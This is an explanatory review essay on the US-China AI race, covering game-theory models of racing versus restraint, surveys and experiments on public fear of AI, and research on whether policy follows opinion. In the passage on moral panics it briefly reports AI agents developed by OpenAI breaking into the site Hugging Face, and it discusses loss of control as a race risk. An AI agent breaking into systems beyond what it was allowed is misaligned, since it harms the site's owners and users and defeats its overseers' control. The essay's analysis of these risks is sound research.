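Accurate information can be more dangerous than no information at all. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 1 and μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
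| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that don't know which of them is ahead have no reason to reduce safety. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point riskier, which cancels the gain. Two teams that know they are nearly level can see that a small reduction in safety would decide the race.

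Less enmity always reduces the danger. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams drops from 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and take more risks when they learn they are close. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. American and Chinese models have been close on public rankings, so publishing more accurate rankings might encourage risk-taking. But rankings cover only the models that people can test,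 so they would miss a secret lead.

### When countries also fear the technology

In *Racing to the Precipice*, somebody always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carefully to do it. A second example, with invented numbers, adds the choice not to race and shows how fear of the technology interacts with fear of a rival. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Let p be the chance that any race ends in disaster, an outcome worth 0 to both.

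| What the two countries do | Value to the first country | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the first country races | 10(1 − p) | 8 | 5 |
| Only the second country races | 2(1 − p) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Both race | 5(1 − p) | 4 | 2.5 |

If the second country holds back, the first can expect 10(1 − p) from racing and 6 from holding back, so racing is better when p is below 0.4. If the second country races, the first can expect 5(1 − p) from racing and 2(1 − p) from holding back, so racing is better unless disaster is certain (p = 1).

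Below 0.4, then, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Above 0.4, each country wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone.

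Fear of the technology is therefore not enough to end the race. Each country also needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. Setting the expected value of holding back equal to that of racing gives the required confidence, 3(1 − p)/(7p − 1). When p is 0.5, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that its rival will too. When p is 0.7, a 23% chance is enough.

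Fear of the rival changes only how confident a country needs to be. If losing to a rival's safe AI is worth 0 instead of 2, the threshold for p stays at 0.4, because it depends on what a country gains by racing alone. But when p is 0.5, the required confidence rises from 60% to 71%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, generalizes the threshold as the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster. In the example, winning alone is worth 4 more than restraint and disaster is worth 6 less, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. If the loss from disaster is nine times the gain from winning, the threshold falls to 10%.

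The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that countries can't escape an AI arms race unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, and that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. The 50% figure is right only if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and most people would consider human extinction worse than that. But Ash's worry about a rival building in secret remains reasonable even when fear of the technology is high.

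Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same switch in a RAND model of two countries. Getting AGI first has value A, and getting it second has value B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below 0.5, of being first. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from a riskier AGI is less than 2, and a stag hunt if it is more. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, also concludes that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to the analysis could create conditions for cooperation.

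In both the RAND model and the numerical example, a second racer adds no danger. But if a rival is already racing with a 50% chance of disaster, and joining in would raise that chance above 80%, a country would do better to stay out, even if it didn't trust the rival at all.

### Is restraint in a country's own interest?

The case for racing to superintelligence usually assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centers before the project was finished. If developers lost control of a system that could defeat any army, their own country would be defenseless too. If they kept control, a small group would have overwhelming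 power at home, which could end American democracy.

Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack an American project if it couldn't steal the results. If it could steal them, the United States would lose much of its lead. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The sample payoffs in their paper don't quite fit this description, because they make holding back the better response to a rival that races. Two of the numbers appear to be swapped, but the written argument doesn't depend on them.

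In another of their examples, a government could still decide to race. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. It also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk of Chinese dominance, so the United States builds. The calculation changes if American restraint would persuade China to hold back, or if building might start a war.

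Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states can each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause, with none. The most important variable is C, which measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Their formulas then give these results:

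- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does better to pause if the other pauses, but to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state does better to pause whatever the other does.

Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, a fourth result is possible, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

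In this model, a state can pause without any trust in its rival because it might still finish first, and would then do so safely. The "moratorium" is therefore more like slow, careful development than a ban. Under a real ban, a state would give up the chance of winning, so the thresholds could be quite different.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite opinion polls, expert statements, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, the government safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. But polls don't measure how governments weigh catastrophe against winning. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

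Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, identify three dangers of a race: a country could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of AI. They are less convinced than Katzke and Futerman that a country would start a war to prevent a rival from building superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over software research is hard to imagine. The risk of war would be greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

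A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is less likely to attack a rival's data centers, but it is also less likely to take precautions against losing control of AI. If warnings about AI persuaded governments that it was powerful but not that it was hard to control, both the race and the risk of war could get worse.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

These models mostly treat a country as one person with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that many people make a country's decisions, and that American politicians face an election every few years. A president might lose votes for falling behind China now, while a disaster might not happen until someone else was in office. The people who run labs also have their own reasons to hurry. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether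 a person dies of old age or lives almost forever. A lab leader with that motive might accept a risk that most citizens would not.

The models also assume that the race ends once one side finishes first. If rivals can catch up within months, as Chinese labs have so far, coming first is worth less and restraint is easier. Abraham and colleagues examine a version in which countries choose again each round until someone develops AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady progress is profitable in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once, but that threat is weaker if accelerating once might be enough to win.

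A second country may keep developing AI after the first has succeeded, and its system could still cause a catastrophe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states' use of risky technology, suggests that this depends on how hostile the states are. In the model, if the rivalry is only moderate or the weaker state isn't very capable, the weaker state uses a risky technology only after catching up.

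Countries may also disagree about the risk. In the second numerical example, suppose one government thinks p is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.2. The second government will race whatever the first does. The first will then race too, even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not. Public warnings might help if they convince the rival that a government's fear is real, but the rival could also suspect that the warnings are a trick to slow it down.

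Disagreement becomes harder to manage with more developers. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

Restraint also depends on being able to check what a rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman point out that checks don't have to be perfect, because a country that greatly fears a race needs only moderate confidence in its rival. They also discuss Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's research on why arms control is rare. Inspections thorough enough to show that a country is keeping its promise may also reveal military secrets.

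Katzke and Futerman admit that this makes a treaty on all AI unlikely, because civilian and military AI look alike and both will be in wide use. They are more optimistic about a treaty on superintelligence, since such a project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. But companies already use enormous data centers both for research and to serve ordinary customers, and satellites can't show what the chips inside are computing. Inspectors, whistleblowers or monitoring devices on the chips would have to reveal that.

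A treaty could limit compute, but checking compliance will probably get harder because developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance. Rendall and his co-authors expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They don't reject treaties, but they think sharing safety research might work even if treaties fail. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

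Better safety methods could, however, encourage countries to race. In the second example, suppose shared research reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to 30%. If the countries were already racing, they are safer. But if they had been holding back because they feared disaster, each would now do better to race, because 30% is below the threshold.

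## What makes people see AI as dangerous, and do messages change their minds?

Whether a country holds back in a race depends partly on how dangerous its people and leaders think AI is. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, beginning with nuclear power and other hazards. Their theories explain some of the hostility to AI, though researchers have tested only parts of them on AI itself. Experiments that test messages about AI give clearer results. A short text can change people's beliefs about AI quite a lot and their support for policies a little. But in the one large experiment that also offered people a petition, no message made them more willing to sign it.

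### Dread, novelty and benefit

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, handguns and nuclear power. They also rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and how well science understands it. These ratings overlapped so much that two factors captured most of the variation. Slovic's later work describes two factors, dread and unknown risk. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once, and unknown risk is high when it seems new, invisible or poorly understood.

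In related work, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th. The League members thought nuclear power killed few people in a normal year but that a single accident could be a catastrophe. The experts mostly ranked hazards by yearly deaths. The two groups meant different things by risk, so better statistics on deaths would not have settled their disagreement.

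The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out a well-known weakness of this approach, which psychologists call psychometric. Dread and novelty explain why the average person fears nuclear power more than skiing, but they explain much less of why some people fear nuclear power more than others do. Dread is also so close in meaning to perceived risk that it is unsurprising the two correlate.

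*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how members of the German public and academic AI experts rated 71 statements about what AI might do in areas such as health care, art and war. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. When judging whether a development would be good overall, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it about a third as much weight as benefit.

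Fear of AI has grown as AI has become much more familiar, so novelty doesn't explain the increase. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research group then based at the University of Oxford. On average, people gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance, level with synthetic biology and below the other 13 global risks in GovAI's *Appendix C*. Only a failure to address climate change scored lower for impact. Yet the Annenberg surveys found that heavy users of AI are less worried than people who don't use it. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid using it.

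Unpredictability seems to matter more. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Those who considered AI's effects on society unpredictable put more weight on safety when choosing between possible regulations.

People also tend to assume that useful technologies are safe. In a study published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues told some participants only that nuclear power had large benefits. Those participants then rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. A general good or bad feeling about a technology seems to guide how people judge both its risks and its benefits. If people judge AI the same way, news of an AI medical breakthrough could reduce their fear of an AI accident, and a higher electricity bill could increase it.

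### How fear spreads

Most people learn about hazards from others. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed that journalists, officials and campaigners amplify some signals about a hazard and weaken others. They called this the social amplification of risk, and argued that the public response can itself cause harm. In 1987, for example, scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine in Goiânia, Brazil. Four people died, but more than 100,000 sought radiation checks, and buyers elsewhere avoided the region's farm products.

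Ortwin Renn, Kasperson and colleagues tested the idea of amplification in 1992 by comparing 128 hazard events. Public reactions depended more on how many people a hazard had exposed than on how much harm it had done. This result is consistent with amplification, but it doesn't show that the media caused those reactions, since journalists also report on what already worries their readers.

There is little evidence on whether media and conversation amplify the perceived risks of AI. Brewer et al. (2022) found that people's use of technology news predicted later changes in their support for AI, while watching science fiction and talking about technology predicted changes only under some conditions. But people choose their own news, and those who follow technology closely may change their minds for other reasons.

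Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a faster process in 1999, which they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. Repeating a story makes it easier for others to recall, and they take its popularity as a sign that it is true. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Activists or companies can start a cascade deliberately by publicizing a vivid case. Kuran and Sunstein relied on histories such as the Love Canal toxic waste scandal in New York State, where they thought people were more afraid than the evidence of harm justified. Such cases can't show how often a scare starts but fails to spread.

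An experiment published in 2019 by Michael Macy and colleagues gives better evidence that opinions can cascade. Participants in separate groups gave their views on unfamiliar issues after seeing whether the Democrats or the Republicans before them had agreed. The same position became Democratic in some groups and Republican in others, depending on who answered early. If opinion on AI develops this way, the parties' eventual positions could depend on which politicians speak first.

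### Values and knowledge

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School argues that people accept or dismiss a danger according to what it implies for their way of life. His theory, cultural cognition, classifies people by whether they prefer hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility. Someone who values free markets has a reason to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because the danger would justify regulation. In 2009 Kahan and colleagues tested this with nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about. People with different values had similar opinions when they were given no information, but their opinions diverged after they read the same balanced account of its risks and benefits.

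Messages about AI have not divided people in this way. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements about AI and automation from fictional politicians. The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. An optimistic statement reduced demand for government intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, while warnings raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. The effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology.

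Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left–right ideology made no difference to what kind of AI regulation people preferred. But left and right don't match Kahan's categories exactly, and other evidence suggests that ideology does matter. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. Ideology may matter more when people have a particular law in mind. In the United States, Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast.

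Teaching people about AI would not necessarily calm them. In European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele rejects the idea that more information can fix public skepticism. Few people know how AI works. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24% knew that language models rely on prediction. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it.

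### Do people who fear AI want to restrict it?

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study support for slowing AI development or banning the most advanced systems. They measured perceived risk with four statements, for example that AI was likely to cause human extinction. It predicted support for restrictions much better than trust did. With trust and demographics held constant, a person one standard deviation more worried than average was about half a standard deviation more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.)

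After adjusting for other factors, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more wanted more restrictions on AI. Without the adjustment, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people who trust those tend to want fewer restrictions.

These are correlations from a single survey. Someone who simply dislikes AI may agree with every gloomy statement about it and every proposal to restrict it.

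Lundgren and Tallberg used a stronger design, a conjoint experiment, in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical regulations that varied randomly in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This random variation let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Participants chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features.

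The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Chinese participants leaned the same way, but too slightly to rule out chance. People in the two leading AI powers also differed from those in most of the other countries in their views on international rules. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese participants preferred national ones.

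This experiment shows what people prefer, but it can't show that making them more worried would change their preference, because the researchers didn't randomly assign perceptions of risk. None of the proposals mentioned losing a lead to another country.

People who fear AI may still want their own country to build more of it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, warning that AI is dangerous could make people who think a rival will build it anyway more supportive of an arms race.

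### Moral panic or reasonable response?

Sociologists call it a moral panic when the public fears a group or thing as a threat to society's values and that fear far exceeds the actual harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how new media have repeatedly provoked such fears, such as those behind a 1950s campaign against comic books. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on fake news, adds that researchers study each new fear without reaching agreement, and that everyone forgets their results when the next technology arrives.

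The same work lists five signs of a moral panic, taken from the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. Polls show plenty of concern about AI and a good deal of consensus. Volatility, meaning that a fear appears and fades suddenly, fits less well because American pessimism about AI has lasted for years. Disproportion is the hardest to judge because it requires comparing the fear with a measure of the real harm.

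Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that fear of AI is an unusual moral panic. In classic moral panics, authorities condemned a marginal group. With AI, they say, the executives and investors who sell the technology spread the alarm themselves, because a product that could end civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable. Luccioni and LaCroix think this fear distracts people from existing harms such as pollution and strain on the grid. They see local resistance to data centers as a direct reaction to those harms, not as part of the panic.

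They also argue that people are often unclear about what they oppose because "AI" covers such different systems. Some experimental evidence supports this. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that reading about AI that saves energy in buildings made Americans more willing to pay for a chatbot, which is a very different product.

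The argument about motives is less convincing. Executives may well gain from making their products sound powerful, but Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that leading researchers have given similar warnings and that thousands of people have signed open letters. As with the claims about China, a seller's motive doesn't make a warning false. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents presented a corporate security failure as an unpredictable quirk. But even if OpenAI is responsible for the failure, the incident can still show that companies don't fully control their systems.

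The argument that hostility to AI is reasonable rests on observable harms and distrust of the companies involved. Residents can compare a data center's promised benefits with their bills and water supply, even if experts dispute how much of a price rise it caused. Ordinary people can't check a lab's safety claims, which is a sensible reason to want an outside regulator.

The evidence that distrust drives support for regulation is mixed. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI, but Lundgren and Tallberg's survey showed no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

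Battiston and colleagues call the public "overly pessimistic" about AI's effect on jobs. That judgment depends on a forecast, as does any claim that people worry too much about losing control of future systems. Researchers can compare fear of a local gas turbine with its measured emissions, but they can't measure the danger from systems that don't exist yet. Calling fear of those systems a panic assumes that the danger is small, which is still in dispute.

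### Messages about an arms race with China

The experiment that bears most directly on the race narrative was part of the 2018 survey. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other participants read one of three messages:

- A nationalist message called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
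- A risk message warned of catastrophic accidents and quoted Elon Musk on a possible third world war.
- A common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents, but quoted Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI and on using it for the good of the world.

Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One favored investing more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other favored cooperating with China even if the United States had to give up some advantages. Averaging the answers published in GovAI's *Appendix B*, without the people who said they didn't know, gives these scores:

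| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Risk of war | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.61 | 0.60 |

GovAI reports that the risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and that the other messages had little effect. The 27% is probably a relative fall in the average score. It can't mean percentage points, because agreement was 49% in the control group and 46% among those who read the risk message. In the table, the average score falls by about 31%, which is close to GovAI's figure, but that is only 0.19 points, or a twentieth of the full scale. Disagreement rose from 14% to 20%, a larger change than the fall in agreement.

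The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents, word for word, but had almost no effect on support for investment. Musk's quotation may explain the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the warning. The difference could also be due to chance, since the experiment compared three messages on two statements and only one of the six results stood out.

The nationalist message may have failed because people already had firm opinions about China. In its 2025 survey, RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership in it, but weren't more worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, a message about AI might do little to change it.

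The evidence on messages about China still comes largely from this experiment, which took place before ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the chip controls. Pollsters have since asked Americans about falling behind China, but they didn't randomly assign messages to test their effects.

### Messages about jobs, and why parties might avoid the issue

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024. Some participants read an optimistic statement that predicted higher productivity and new jobs, some read a pessimistic one that predicted fewer and worse jobs, and others read a balanced one that combined the two. They had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted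 intervention and 45% were willing to sign.

| Statement | Wanted intervention (percentage points) | Willing to sign a petition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement therefore persuaded about one person in 15 to favor intervention, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

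Battiston and his co-authors think this helps explain why parties had said so little about AI. A party usually looks for an issue that divides voters and brings out its own supporters, but the statements moved people toward the middle or discouraged them from signing anything. They also gave parties little guidance about what to offer, since all three, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. And because nobody knows who will gain or lose most from AI, a party can't easily tell which voters to court.

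This explanation fits a party that wants to promote AI better than one that wants to restrain it. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention and didn't discourage signing, so a party critical of AI could benefit at little risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center saw an opportunity for either party, because concern about AI was bipartisan and the public was waiting to see what politicians would do.

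American candidates did campaign on AI in 2026. By then, many voters had encountered the issue through a proposed data center or a higher electricity bill, whereas the experiment had tested general statements about the economy. A data center is a specific project that local officials can refuse to permit, so a candidate can make voters a definite promise about it.

### Messages about benefits, harms and the environment

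Very short messages have little effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested brief texts and pictures on Americans. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read a sentence about social progress, and 55% among those who read a sentence that mentioned the end of humanity.

Longer texts change attitudes more. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 American adults read either a mock news article of roughly 400 words or, as a control, only a definition of AI. One article described how AI would improve health care, jobs, safety and education, and another described harms in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the negative article reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the positive one raised it by 0.24. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points,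 but the positive one did not reduce it.

The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other avoids this problem. They ended up 0.9 points apart on support for developing AI.

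Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans in 2025. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The control group's average was 8.5. A text about energy savings raised the average by about 21 points, and one about energy use and emissions lowered it by 29. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

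The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although it discussed only the environment. This fits Finucane and Slovic's finding that people's general feeling about something guides several of their judgments about it. People who read the negative text also said they would use AI less, but it didn't change their preference between AI-enabled and ordinary household appliances.

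Policy preferences moved much less than beliefs in both experiments. The negative environmental text changed beliefs about the environment by 15% of the full scale, but increased support for regulating AI companies by only 3%. For the negative news article, the figures were 13% for beliefs about AI's effects and 3.5% for support for regulation. This may be partly because many people already wanted regulation. People can also accept that AI uses a lot of electricity and still doubt that a new law would do much good.

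Negative messages often had larger effects than positive ones, but not always. The positive environmental text raised support for subsidizing AI in heating and cooling systems by 15 points, more than twice the drop caused by the negative text. The positive text was about energy use in buildings, so it gave people a direct reason to support the subsidy.

### Does the effect last, and does it survive the other side's argument?

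Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. A follow-up of that size had a fair chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect, but would probably have missed an effect half as large. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have obscured any remaining effect.

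Other kinds of message can have longer-lasting effects. Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2018) found that newspaper opinion articles on several policy issues still had about half their initial effect after ten days, and that it faded little over the rest of the month. Such articles give readers facts and arguments, while a politician's statement may mainly remind people of worries they already have.

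Most of these experiments also show each participant only one side of the argument. Outside an experiment, someone who hears that AI will destroy jobs will probably soon hear that it will create them. The balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the effect of hearing both. If good and bad news counted equally, this statement should have raised demand for intervention by about 2 points, halfway between the effects of the other two statements. It raised demand by 4, which suggests that the bad news counted for more, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

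The effect of a single reading may also poorly predict the effect of years of news coverage. Repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, especially if each story reports a new event. It could also have less and less effect on people who have already made up their minds.

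## When has public fear changed the course of a technology?

A change in public opinion about AI does not by itself slow development. Governments have restricted some widely feared technologies and allowed others to go ahead. Europe grows almost no genetically modified crops, for example, but public alarm delayed the laboratory research that made those crops possible by only months. American nuclear power is the most famous case, but its decline began before most Americans had turned against it.

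### Does policy follow opinion?

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, looked for questions that American pollsters had repeated in the same words between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly, and checked whether and how policy had changed by a year later. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%, and had not changed in nearly all the rest. When policy changed, it followed opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time expected by chance. The match was closest for large, lasting shifts on issues that people cared about. Page and Shapiro thought that opinion was often a cause of policy, but they warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general.

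Policy also affects opinion. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that stops the heating once a room is warm enough. In his model, the public's demand for more of a policy (R) is the gap between the level it prefers (P\*) and the actual level (P):

R = P\* − P

Wlezien tested this with yearly surveys that asked whether the United States was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defense and five social programs. Demand for further spending fell when Congress appropriated more money and rose when it appropriated less.

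Polls on whether AI is moving too fast measure the gap between its perceived speed and the speed people want. If AI speeds up, more people will say "too fast" even if nobody has changed their mind about the right speed. The model also implies that a modest law could weaken the pressure for a strict one. Suppose the current rules rate 20 on a 100-point scale of strictness, and the public wants 60. A law that raises them to 45 cuts the unmet demand from 40 points to 15, although people still want 60.

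People have to notice a policy before they can adjust to it. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports that Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that television and newspapers give a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds. But their evidence is mostly about spending. Rules for testing AI models get much less coverage than the defense budget, so opinion may adjust to them slowly or not at all.

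The best-known challenge to the idea that ordinary people influence policy is a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They recorded whether the government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of pollsters asking about them between 1981 and 2002. They compared the influence of middle-income people, affluent people (at the 90th percentile of income), and powerful interest groups. On its own, middle-income support predicted adoption fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the analysis included all three groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence.

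Bashir (2015) replied that middle-income and affluent people have such similar opinions that this method can't reliably tell their influence apart. When he simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, the method still estimated essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of the 185 where they disagreed. Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups differ, policy ends up about where it would if officials listened only to the middle class. These replies seriously weaken the claim that only the rich matter, but they don't prove that average citizens influence policy, because the agreement between the groups makes anyone's influence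 hard to isolate.

Both sides agree that change is hard to achieve. By Bashir's count of the same data, the government adopted only 47% of the changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted, and 52% of those that at least 80% of affluent Americans wanted. Government deadlock stops a feared technology if the law requires official approval for it, and otherwise lets it continue.

### Attention and accidents

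Companies have the most influence over rules that few people watch. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied whether countries allow hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules for them. Managers therefore largely wrote those rules, relying more on skilled lobbying and legislators' deference to their expertise than on campaign donations. Culpepper concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

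Public attention gives weaker groups a chance to win but doesn't guarantee it. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax. Business groups united against the tax and presented it as a threat to small companies. The press repeated the argument, which helped turn voters against the proposal. But Swiss business lost other well-publicized votes, on immigration and executive pay.

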